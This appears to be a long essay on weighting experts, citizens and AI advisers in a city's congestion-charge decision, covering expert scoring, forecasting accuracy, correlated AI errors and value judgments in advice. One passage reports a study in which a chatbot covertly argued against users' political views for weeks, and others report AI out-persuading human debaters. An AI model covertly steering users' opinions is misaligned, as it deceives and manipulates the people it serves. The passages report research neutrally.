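The best-developed way to score experts is Roger Cooke's "classical model", which dates from the 1980s. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation* that experts answer two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones the decision-maker cares about. The calibration questions come from the same field and have answers that the analysts know or soon will, but the experts don't. In the city's case, a calibration question might ask how much journey times changed in another town after it closed a bridge.

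For each quantity, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that she is 90% sure contains the true value. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about one true value in ten should fall outside her ranges. With ten questions, there is still a 7% chance that three or more will fall outside. The chance of five or more is 0.2%, so an expert who misses that often is probably overconfident. Her statistical accuracy score is a probability of this kind, calculated from where the true values fall relative to all her estimates.

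She also gets an information score, which is higher if her ranges are narrow. Her weight is the product of the two scores. Accuracy scores can differ between experts by factors of thousands, while information scores typically differ by a factor of about three, so an expert can't make up for very poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges. For example, an expert with an accuracy score of 0.5 and an information score of 1 would get 25 times the weight of one with scores of 0.01 and 2. In the standard version, experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight.

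Researchers have used this method on policy questions. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), experts forecast what food prices would be after Britain left the European Union, and the facilitator based the calibration questions on past changes in food prices.

In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) examined 49 studies with 516 experts, only 133 of whom passed a conventional test of statistical accuracy. The researchers repeatedly calculated performance weights from about 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. These weights scored better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

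This is good evidence that experts differ in lasting ways, but weaker evidence that the council would get better advice. The weighted combinations were somewhat less statistically accurate than the equal ones and scored better overall because their ranges were narrower. Whether narrower ranges justify the loss of accuracy depends on the decision. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that early tests judged the method by its own scoring formula, on the same questions used to set the weights. Cooke and colleagues tested the weights on questions that had not been used to set them, but their main comparison still used the method's own score.

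The weights can also be unstable. A study of ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one test run, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which questions the analysts used.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) suggests that the cutoff causes some of the problem. In simulations with eight experts and 20 calibration questions, performance weights without an optimised cutoff reduced errors on new questions by 13–19% compared with equal weights. Optimising the cutoff gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts and removed most or all of the benefit. A council that scores its nine experts should therefore probably give most of them some weight.

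### Letting the vote set the weights

Cooke's method would be a lot of work for 1,001 residents. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (Manfredi, 2026) proposes that voters test one another. Each participant writes multiple-choice questions about the issue, and others rate them for relevance, accuracy and bias. Everyone then answers a random selection of the approved questions before voting. Correct answers earn a point, and wrong ones lose enough that guessing earns nothing on average. People with higher scores get more weight, up to a limit.

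Manfredi proves that giving more weight to more competent people increases the average margin in favour of the right answer, but the right answer may not win more often. Suppose three equally weighted people are right 60%, 65% and 70% of the time. Giving all the weight to the most competent person increases the average margin from 0.3 to 0.4 but reduces the group's accuracy from 72% to 70%.

The proposal also does not account for manipulation, such as campaigners writing questions that favour people who agree with them. Even an honest test could have the same selection bias as a voter exam.

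Strnad shows that voters could also set their own weights. Suppose everyone has 100 votes, and the council asks each person to cast 50 times their log-odds weight. An expert who knows her competence is 0.8 would cast 69 votes, and a citizen who knows hers is 0.55 would cast 10. If they all know their own competence and want only the right answer, the result is as accurate as if a planner who knew everyone's competence had set the weights. But residents who felt strongly about the charge would probably cast all 100 votes, and Cooke's results suggest that even experts are poor judges of their own uncertainty.

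### The record of experts and crowds

In the 1980s, according to Harford (2026) in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. For what became the best-known study of expert accuracy, he recruited 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics, and collected more than 80,000 of their probability estimates over about two decades.

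Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that experts' forecasts were slightly worse on average than assigning each possible outcome the same probability, and clearly worse than simple statistical extrapolation. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as faster growth, slower growth or no real change. Specialists did no better in their own field than experts from other fields. But the experts easily beat Berkeley undergraduates who had read short briefings, so the study does not show that knowledge is useless.

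Later tournaments found people who forecast much better, and Tetlock's team called the best of them superforecasters. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, sponsored one of these tournaments from 2011 to 2015. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites it as evidence that tracking accuracy can identify people who substantially outperform ordinary baselines.

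A later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, compares superforecasters with subject experts. It covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The general public's forecasts are only a little less accurate than those of superforecasters. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports error scores from ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting ability, of 0.096 for superforecasters and about 0.121 for the public. The score is the average squared gap between the probability and what happened, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Someone who gave a 69% probability to everything that happened would match the superforecasters' score, and someone who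 gave 65% would match the public's. The questions were about world events in general, so the gap between transport engineers and residents on a traffic question could be much larger.

### AI systems catch up with the best forecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, combines several language models with automated news searches. It also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

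Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison gets less reliable over time. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that a system would do well on market questions by copying the market's current price, which forecasters see with each question. None of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested could be shown to beat that price.

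The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the outdated baseline by giving people and AI systems the same new questions. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters competed against the ten best AI systems on 99 questions, and the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems. The AI team scored 1.25 points per question below the professionals, a difference that could be due to chance. A year earlier, the AI team had been 20 points behind. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts the next season's gap at 0.26 points, which could also easily be due to chance.

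The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, but not every system a council might buy does. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. Adding more systems doesn't always help. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 AI systems scored 12 points below the professionals, much worse than the ten best. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) also found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that many models make similar mistakes, so a second one may add little.

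### From forecasts to the effects of a policy

Most of these tests use questions about what will happen, such as whether the average journey will be shorter next year. A council needs to know what its decision will change, so it has to ask conditional questions, such as whether the average journey will be shorter if it introduces the charge. Alexander reports that about a year before his article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Specialists he spoke to thought that AI systems had improved since then but were still worse than the top superforecasters on these questions.

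Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what the charge does. Suppose cities usually introduce a charge in the year they open a new tram line. Journeys may get shorter after nearly every charge even if the trams cause all of the improvement. Someone who predicts shorter journeys will be right, but the council will still not know whether to buy the cameras.

One remedy is to forecast journey times with and without the charge under many combinations of other conditions, such as new trams or higher fuel prices. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but knows of no study showing how well it works. Researchers at the institute plan to test AI systems on a strategy game, because they can replay a saved game with one decision changed, which a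 city cannot do with its traffic. Skill in the game would therefore be only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting the effects of a congestion charge.

Good forecasters can also fail in an unfamiliar field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI specialists and superforecasters badly underestimated progress on tests of AI ability. The specialists were better calibrated by the second year, while the superforecasters kept underestimating it. This is one small experiment, but it gives a council some reason to consult subject specialists as well as people with good general forecasting records.

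### Why governments have so few scores

Colson and Cooke note that people turn to experts when they can't observe the quantity they care about, so they can rarely check the answers. Forecasts about government decisions are even harder to check. A city might introduce a congestion charge once in a generation, so its engineers have no local record to build on. Effects on house prices or children's lungs may take decades to appear, and by then the people who predicted them have retired. If the council rejects the charge, nobody finds out whether the experts' forecast for it was right.

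Calibration questions help only if they resemble the decision. Someone who predicts traffic well after a bridge closure may not know how drivers will respond to a price. Colson and Cooke also mention the view that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on people's behaviour. The analysts have no answer key for how much hardship poorer drivers should bear, so p has no agreed meaning and the formula cannot supply a weight.

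### Equal weights as a fallback

The simplest fallback is to count everyone equally. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that simple majority rule is the best rule if everyone is equally competent and the options are symmetric. According to Shapley and Grofman, it may be nearly the best in large groups even if competence varies. Equal weights also require no test of competence, which leaves less to manipulate or dispute.

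Equal weights do badly when weak sources greatly outnumber strong ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), which applied Cooke's method to language models, found that equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but fragile when some were unreliable. The poor result of the 274-system team fits this pattern. A council could therefore use whatever records exist to choose a sound panel and then count its members equally, as Metaculus does with its top ten.

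Counting everyone equally works less well for combining nine experts with 1,001 citizens, because it leaves the experts with almost no influence. The next table shows how often the city would get the right answer with each of three weights if it has misjudged people's competence. The table assumes everyone judges independently.

| Each expert counts as | Experts 0.8, citizens 0.55 | Experts 0.8, citizens 0.51 | Experts 0.6, citizens 0.55 |
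|---|---|---|---|
| 1 citizen | over 99.9% | 79% | 99.9% |
| 7 citizens | over 99.9% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 111 citizens | 98.6% | 98% | 79% |

Counting everyone equally fails if the citizens are barely better than a coin toss, while giving the two groups equal total weight, so that each expert counts as 111 citizens, fails if the experts are worse than the council thought. Counting each expert as seven citizens is always close to the best of the three options in this table, so a rough estimate of competence can be useful even when it is wrong.

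That protection disappears if something misleads the public as a whole. If each expert is right 80% of the time and each citizen 48% of the time, the weighted vote is right only about 47% of the time when an expert's vote counts seven times as much as a citizen's, but still 98% of the time when it counts 111 times as much. The council therefore needs some evidence that residents do better than chance on this kind of question, such as the accuracy of their predictions about earlier road schemes, before it chooses a moderate weight.

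## What happens when everyone consults the same AI?

Weighted voting, like Condorcet's theorem, relies on people judging independently, which they can fail to do even if they never speak to one another. Suppose the 1,001 residents vote in secret without discussing the congestion charge, but most have read the same newspaper article about a charge in another city. If the article is wrong, many of them will make the same mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann call an influence like this a common cause. Shared evidence is the most obvious kind, but a shared method or an overheated room can have the same effect.

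Common causes usually lead to correlated errors, meaning that people tend to make mistakes on the same questions. Suppose two neighbours read the same article. If we learn that one got the answer wrong, it's more likely that the article was misleading and that the other got it wrong too. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but it doesn't remove this correlation.

A chatbot that residents consult at home is also a common cause of their views. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper about forecasting, calls this a new form of social influence, in which many people privately consult a single authoritative source that is always available.

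### Why large groups are not infallible

One way to rescue Condorcet's theorem is to take the shared evidence as given. Once we know what was in the article, we learn nothing more about one resident's mistake from her neighbour's, so independence becomes plausible again. But the competence premise then becomes doubtful, because people who are right about most questions are usually wrong when the evidence is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer in a security video. A juror will rarely get this case right unless, perhaps, she ignores the video.

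This has been called the fundamental tension between independence and competence. People may well be right more than half the time across all the questions they face, but their errors are correlated. If we consider only one question with fixed evidence, their errors may be independent, but most people may be wrong. Assuming both independence and competence is therefore almost never justified.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's repaired theorem keeps the premise of independence given the shared circumstances, but weakens the competence premise. Competence can now vary from question to question, as long as each level above one half is at least as common as the level equally far below it. For example, a competence of 0.6 must be at least as common as 0.4. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability approaches a ceiling, which is below 1 unless people are better than a coin toss on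 every question. The ceiling is the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer.

Suppose the public evidence about road charges is helpful three times out of four and misleading the rest of the time. Each resident has a competence of 0.6 when the evidence is helpful and 0.4 when it is misleading, so the average is still 0.55.

| Group | Correct majority if errors are independent | Correct majority with this shared evidence |
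|---|---|---|
| 1 resident | 55% | 55% |
| 101 residents | 84% | 74% |
| 1,001 residents | 99.9% | 75% |

A million residents would also be right 75% of the time, because a group cannot do better than the evidence its members share.

A group might exceed this limit if each member gathered new evidence, as doctors do when each runs a separate test on the same patient. Residents who time their own journeys do something similar. Dietrich and Spiekermann doubt that such evidence is ever fully independent, and in the city a week of roadworks could distort everyone's timings.

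Under the repaired theorem, people who exchange evidence before voting don't violate the independence premise, because that evidence becomes part of their shared circumstances. The evidence may also make them more competent. This answers some theorists' worry that people who talk before voting lose their independence, but it doesn't cover people who simply copy a confident speaker's vote.

### An AI as opinion leader

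In 1989, Boland, Proschan and Tong modelled a vote in which each voter either adopts an opinion leader's answer or relies on her own judgment. An AI that everyone consults can be the opinion leader in this model.

Let p be a resident's competence when she judges alone, and π the probability that she adopts the AI's answer instead. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, writes out what follows:

- If the AI is right, each resident is right with probability p + π(1 − p).
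- If the AI is wrong, each resident is right with probability p − πp, because she has to rely on her own judgment and also get it right.

In a very large group, the share of people who are right will be close to these probabilities. The majority can therefore overcome the AI's mistakes only if p − πp is above 1/2, which means that

π < 1 − 1/(2p).

For residents with a competence of 0.55, the limit is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%. If more than 9% of them follow the AI, a huge electorate will be right exactly when the AI is right. For experts with a competence of 0.8, the limit is 37.5%.

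The change is more gradual among 1,001 residents:

| Probability of following the AI | Correct majority when the AI is right | Correct majority when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5% | over 99.9% | 92% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 38% |
| 20% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Even a very accurate AI can do harm this way. Suppose it is right 90% of the time and each resident follows it with probability 0.2. Each resident's accuracy then rises from 55% to 62%, but the majority's accuracy falls from 99.9% to 90%.

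Following the AI is a loss only if the residents would have done better without it. If each resident had a 51% chance of being right, their majority would be right 74% of the time without the AI, and following it would raise that to 90%. Either way, the council would learn almost nothing from the vote that it couldn't learn by asking the AI directly, even though the vote would look like the separate opinions of a thousand people. If the council's own AI adviser used the same model and treated the residents' replies as evidence, it would be counting its own answer many times over.

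The calculation assumes that the AI gives everybody the same answer, but some chatbots don't. *Advising or Convincing?* found that, in tests of policy questions, the user's lean influenced GPT-5.6 Terra's answers far more than the model's opinion did. A chatbot like that probably wouldn't push everyone towards the same mistake, but it might confirm whatever mistake each resident started with.

### How far people follow an AI

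The model also assumes that people follow the AI as often when it is wrong as when it is right. The limit depends on how often people give up a correct answer because the AI disagrees. Some experiments measure this by having people answer a question, see an AI's advice and then answer again.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked participants to predict people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend and whether speed-daters would want to meet again. Participants were right about 64% of the time before they saw any advice, which puts the limit at 22%. When a single AI adviser was wrong, participants who had been right gave up their correct answers in 27% of cases on reoffending, 44% on dating and 51% on income, all above the limit. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found a lower figure of about 20% across ten datasets, many of which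 involved trained professionals. Even that would be more than twice the limit for residents with a competence of 0.55. But residents who have strong views on driving may be harder to sway than people answering unfamiliar questions for a study.

Talking to an AI can change people's views on policy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for British policies in text chats. Of the participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. They were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

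The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. When Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This makes the result more relevant to the city, because a resident who asks a chatbot about the charge will usually get a long answer within seconds.

Outside such experiments, most people rarely discuss a given policy with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a specific payment had moved by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, although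 a finer scale showed a very small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40% of that group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

A shift of 21 points means at least 21% of people changed their answer, well over the 9% limit. However, Velez and colleagues measured support for a policy, not a factual judgment, and they had told the chatbot to argue one side. A chatbot that gives a balanced answer about journey times would probably have less influence. But a council consultation makes people think about the charge, and some residents will paste its questions straight into a chatbot. The low figure from ordinary use may therefore not apply during a consultation.

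### The effective number of voters

Residents don't all use the same chatbot, which would help if different AI systems made different mistakes. To see how much, we need a measure of how far correlated errors reduce the value of extra voters. A common one is the effective number of voters:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of people and ρ is the average correlation between two people's errors. The correlation is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together.

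*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives the formula from how much the average vote varies by chance. If one vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. A correlation of ρ between votes raises this to v[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. The effective number is the number of independent voters whose average would vary by the same amount.

If the correlation ρ is 0.1, the 1,001 citizens count as about ten independent voters, and adding more citizens can never raise that number above 1/ρ, or ten. A majority of about ten independent voters with a competence of 0.55 would be right only about 62% of the time. With the same correlation, the nine experts count as five independent voters, and a majority of five with a competence of 0.8 would be right 94% of the time. The experts lose much less accuracy because theirs never depended on having many voters.

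The formula is only an approximation, because groups with the same average correlation can err together in different ways. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on AI trading signals, points out that even with three voters, the correlations between pairs do not determine how accurate the majority will be, because they do not fix how often all three are right at once.

For 1,001 citizens with a competence of 0.55 and a correlation of 0.1, the majority's accuracy can vary widely depending on how the correlation arises. Suppose that one time in ten everybody copies the same equally competent person, and otherwise they all judge independently. The majority is then right 95% of the time. If instead each citizen separately follows one equally competent opinion leader with probability 0.32, the correlation is still 0.1, but the majority is right only 55% of the time.

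Very small correlations can also matter. Karge shows that when the leader and the voters are equally competent, the correlation ρ equals π². At the 9% limit, ρ is therefore only about 0.008, which a council could easily overlook in a survey of its residents.

### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) draws on evidence from more than 350 models. On one test with four possible answers per question, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. If that pattern has continued, people who switch to better models may be getting more accurate but less varied answers.

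Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human readers had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72% of the time, almost the same as the best single model, whereas independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

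A panel can still be useful when its members' votes are far from independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check product descriptions and estimated that their votes were worth only about 2.6 independent ones, but the panel was still more accurate than any single judge.

Law is closer to a government adviser's work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often missed the right answer.

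Manrique and colleagues blame correlated errors, but the weaker models must also have contributed, since every model had one vote and the lowest score was 0.577. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten points above their average. A council that can test models on questions like its own should therefore choose the best one or two. If it can't, a vote is safer than picking a model at random.

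Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to tricky questions. The correlation between openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6. Asking the same model again was nearly useless, because its answers were almost perfectly correlated. (They measured correlation between the hidden scores behind the models' yes-or-no votes, which is higher than the correlation between the votes themselves, so 0.6 does not belong in the formula for effective voters.)

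In their simplest model, even an endlessly large committee is wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where p is each member's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For members who are right 80% of the time with a correlation of 0.6, this gives an error rate of about 14%. Adding any number of models to the first would therefore remove less than a third of its errors.

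Li and Hai also varied the number of votes a committee needed to accept a proposal. Setting this threshold according to the losses from the two possible mistakes and the measured correlations reduced total losses from errors by about 16% compared with simple majority voting. Most of the improvement came from considering the losses, and less than a fifth from considering the correlations. For example, a council that would regret useless cameras more than a missed opportunity could require seven of nine models to favour the charge, even if it didn't know how their errors were related.

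### Asking people before they see the AI's answer

Berger and colleagues tested a simple way to keep human and AI judgments separate. A person and an AI each answer the question without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This gives the same result as a majority vote among the three, but the second person is needed only when the first two disagree.

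They recombined more than 41,000 human decisions from existing datasets to compare this method with the usual one, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrests. The separate judgments were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The second person was needed in 22–49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

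The main reason was that people often ignored good advice. When the AI was right and a person had initially disagreed, the person accepted its advice only 34% of the time. An independent tie-breaker sided with a correct AI 71% of the time.

When the AI was wrong, however, the separate method did about 12 points worse than the usual one. Tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, because the cases that misled the AI tended to mislead people as well, and keeping people apart from the AI doesn't prevent that. The separate method did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. On these figures, it would lose its advantage if the AI's accuracy fell to roughly 53%.

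The council could easily apply part of this method by having its nine experts write down their forecasts before they see the AI adviser's. It can't stop residents from using chatbots at home, but it can ask them about things a chatbot wouldn't know, such as how late their bus was last week.

Another possible remedy is for people to abstain when they are unsure. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) proves that a large group can still approach certainty if its members learn from feedback how reliable they are and only the confident ones vote. But the theorem assumes that their private judgments are independent. If an AI has misled everyone, the people it has made most confident may be the ones who vote.

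### Small panels and visible disagreement

An official could also consult several AI advisers instead of one. Tsuchiya and Baba tested this with panels of one, three or five. People made more accurate decisions with three advisers than with one in two of the three tasks, and their accuracy on the income task rose from about 71% to 74%. Five brought no further benefit. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by a language model. Panels of actual language models might help less if their errors are more alike.

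Agreement within the panel strongly influenced participants. When all three advisers were wrong about someone's income, participants who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time. When one adviser dissented from the wrong majority, these participants kept it 60% of the time. The pattern was the same in the other two tasks. But when a panel of five split three to two, people gained nothing from the advice.

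Officials who consult larger panels will have to accept more disagreement. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often a panel splits, with at least two advisers on each side. Among 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but a split still occurs 61% of the time. As the panel grows, a split becomes nearly inevitable. If each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. At 70%, this happens with 14 advisers.

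The same formula applies to the city's nine experts. If they judge independently, each with a competence of 0.8, at least two will be on each side 56% of the time, even though their majority is right 98% of the time. A councillor who sees a seven-to-two split should not conclude that the experts are unreliable.

Unanimity can be a worse sign than some disagreement. Nine independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time would all agree only about 13% of the time. If the council consulted nine AI systems and they agreed on nearly everything, the questions might be easy. But the council should also check whether the systems share an underlying model or rely on the same few documents, since a shared mistake would also produce agreement.

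## Which parts of a policy question have a correct answer?

Calculating how often a panel or a majority is right makes sense only if the question has a right answer. Some critics of jury theorems, including Duncan Black in 1958 and David Miller in 1992, have suggested that political questions often don't have one. On this view, people disagree about a congestion charge because they want different things, so a vote on it cannot be accurate or inaccurate.

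Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that whether a policy question has a correct answer depends on how it is worded. The UK's 2016 referendum on European Union membership could have asked voters for a preference, by asking whether they preferred to remain, or for a judgment that could be wrong, by asking whether membership was better for the UK. The actual ballot asked whether the UK "should" remain or leave. Whether that question has a correct answer depends on what "should" means and on whether there are facts about what countries ought to do.

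The same applies to the city's consultation. If the council asks whether the city "should" introduce the charge, some people will answer with a forecast, some with a wish and some with a moral view. Dietrich and Spiekermann think this kind of ambiguity is often a bigger problem in politics than a lack of facts.

What the majority prefers is itself a factual question. A random sample of 1,001 residents would normally show support across the whole city to within about three percentage points. People can also be wrong about their own preferences. A driver may expect to hate the charge and then find she likes the quieter streets.

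A moral question can have a factual answer if people have already agreed on a standard. Suppose the city adopted a rule last year that no transport policy may cost a low-income household more than 2% of its income. Whether the charge breaks that rule is a matter of fact, even for someone who thinks morality is a human invention. People can still dispute whether 2% was the right limit.

Some democrats think that a decision needs only a fair procedure, so it doesn't matter whether policy questions have correct answers. Christensen, Holst and Molander (2022), in *Expertise, Policy-making and Democracy*, object that if no decision were better than any other, it would be hard to see why people argue about policies before a vote and keep arguing afterwards. Such arguing shows that people treat political questions as having better and worse answers, but it doesn't prove that they are right to, since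 some of it may be an attempt to change what other people want.

### Citizens choose the ends and experts choose the means

If some parts of a policy question are factual and others are not, an obvious solution is to assign them to different people. The philosopher Thomas Christiano has developed the best-known version of this idea. Prijić-Samaržija (2015) explains in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* that Christiano wants citizens to choose society's aims and judge how well the government pursues them, while experts work out which laws and policies would achieve those aims.

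Citizens cannot check most of the experts' work, so Christiano relies on indirect safeguards. Experts from rival parties look for mistakes in each other's reasoning, and those who prove incompetent or dishonest can lose their positions. Many people also understand part of a field outside their own. An economist on the council may not be able to build a traffic model, but she can probably tell whether its assumptions about prices are sensible. Finally, citizens have some reason to trust experts who share their aims.

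The coronavirus pandemic shows why the division is attractive. Christensen and colleagues point out that epidemiologists knew more than most people about how the virus spread, but had no special knowledge of how to weigh deaths against economic losses and restrictions on civil liberties.

In the city, residents might say that they want shorter journeys and no serious hardship for low earners, and the engineers would design a charge to meet those aims. But suppose the engineers find that a flat charge would cut journey times by 12% and cost a low-paid driver £600 a year, while a discounted charge would cut them by 8% and cost her £150. The residents' stated aims don't determine which is better. Somebody has to decide whether the extra four percentage points justify charging each low-paid driver another £450 a year. That is a question about ends, but nobody could have asked it until the experts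 had worked on the means.

People can also care about the means themselves. A resident may object to cameras that record her movements, however well they reduce traffic. The division of labour can still work despite both problems if the experts keep bringing new choices back to the citizens, but not if the citizens hand over to the experts only once.

### Value judgments in technical work

A more serious objection is that experts make value judgments even when they answer purely factual questions. Rudner (1953) gave the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept one, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt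 buckles has no defects.

The council's engineers face the same decision. Suppose the evidence gives a 70% probability that the charge will cut journey times by a tenth. If installing useless cameras would be as bad as missing the chance to cut journey times, the threshold is 50%, and the engineers should report that the charge will work. If useless cameras would be three times as bad, the threshold rises to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, as in a weighted vote, and they should report that the evidence is too weak. Two engineers who agree about traffic could therefore give the council different advice because they disagree about how bad each mistake would be.

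Defenders of value-free science reasonably reply that the engineers should report the 70% and let the councillors choose the threshold. Rudner answered that reporting a probability of 70% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 70%, so the same problem returns. This seems weaker than his original argument, because reporting 70% instead of 72% will rarely do much harm, and the engineers can give a range if they are unsure.

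Still, someone has to put the probabilities from the engineers' model into a councillor's briefing. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion. She argues that people who advise governments have to make value judgments for practical reasons. The philosopher Gregor Betz has cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which states how uncertain its findings are, as evidence that scientists can avoid such judgments. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that even the IPCC has to "translate" claims. On the panel's scale, for instance, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. A scientist who thinks the probability is between 60% and 70% has to decide whether to write "likely", and may reasonably consider what readers will do if she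 does.

An AI adviser constantly does this kind of translation. When it shortens a forty-page traffic study to two sentences, it has to choose between "will", "should" and "may", and leave out most of the study's reasons for doubt.

### Whose journeys count?

Experts also have to decide which outcomes to measure. Suppose 20,000 people drive into the centre each day, and their journeys take 30 minutes on average. After the charge begins, 16,000 of them still drive and take 26 minutes, while 4,000 switch to the bus and take 40 minutes.

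| People included | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who still drive | 30 minutes | 26 minutes | 13% shorter |
| Everyone who used to drive | 30 minutes | 28.8 minutes | 4% shorter |

The road charge has cut journey times by a tenth if the engineers count only the remaining drivers, but not if they count everyone who drove before it was introduced. Both calculations are correct, and which one matters to someone depends on whether they care about congestion or about the people priced off the road.

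Rudner reports that earlier defenders of value-free science accepted that choosing a question involves values, but held that the choice comes before the science starts and is not part of it. By the same argument, once the council has said whose journeys it means, the engineers can answer without further moral judgment. They could also report both figures, or give conditional advice, such as which design is best if the council puts low earners first and which is best if it puts speed first.

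These replies work well for a few large choices that somebody has noticed. But a traffic model contains hundreds of smaller ones, such as how to treat cyclists or how many years ahead to look, and no council can vote on them all. The philosopher Heather Douglas writes in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers tried to protect science by separating how scientists discover ideas from how they justify them, but could not keep values entirely out of the justification. In later work she proposed that scientists may let values affect how much evidence they demand, but must not treat a value as a reason to believe something. For example, an engineer may ask for stronger evidence that a scheme works because a useless one would hurt poorer drivers, but her dislike of the scheme is not a reason to conclude that it is useless.

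So the division between ends and means is useful but incomplete. Experts can do most of the technical work without deciding the city's aims, provided they say which value judgments they made and the council can ask them to redo the calculation using different ones. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about these judgments because scientists who ignore them end up making them haphazardly.

### Combining preferences

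Weighting people by competence makes sense for the 1,001 citizens' judgments but not for their preferences, because there is no correct answer for the combined preferences to match. A rule for combining preferences can still be fair or unfair.

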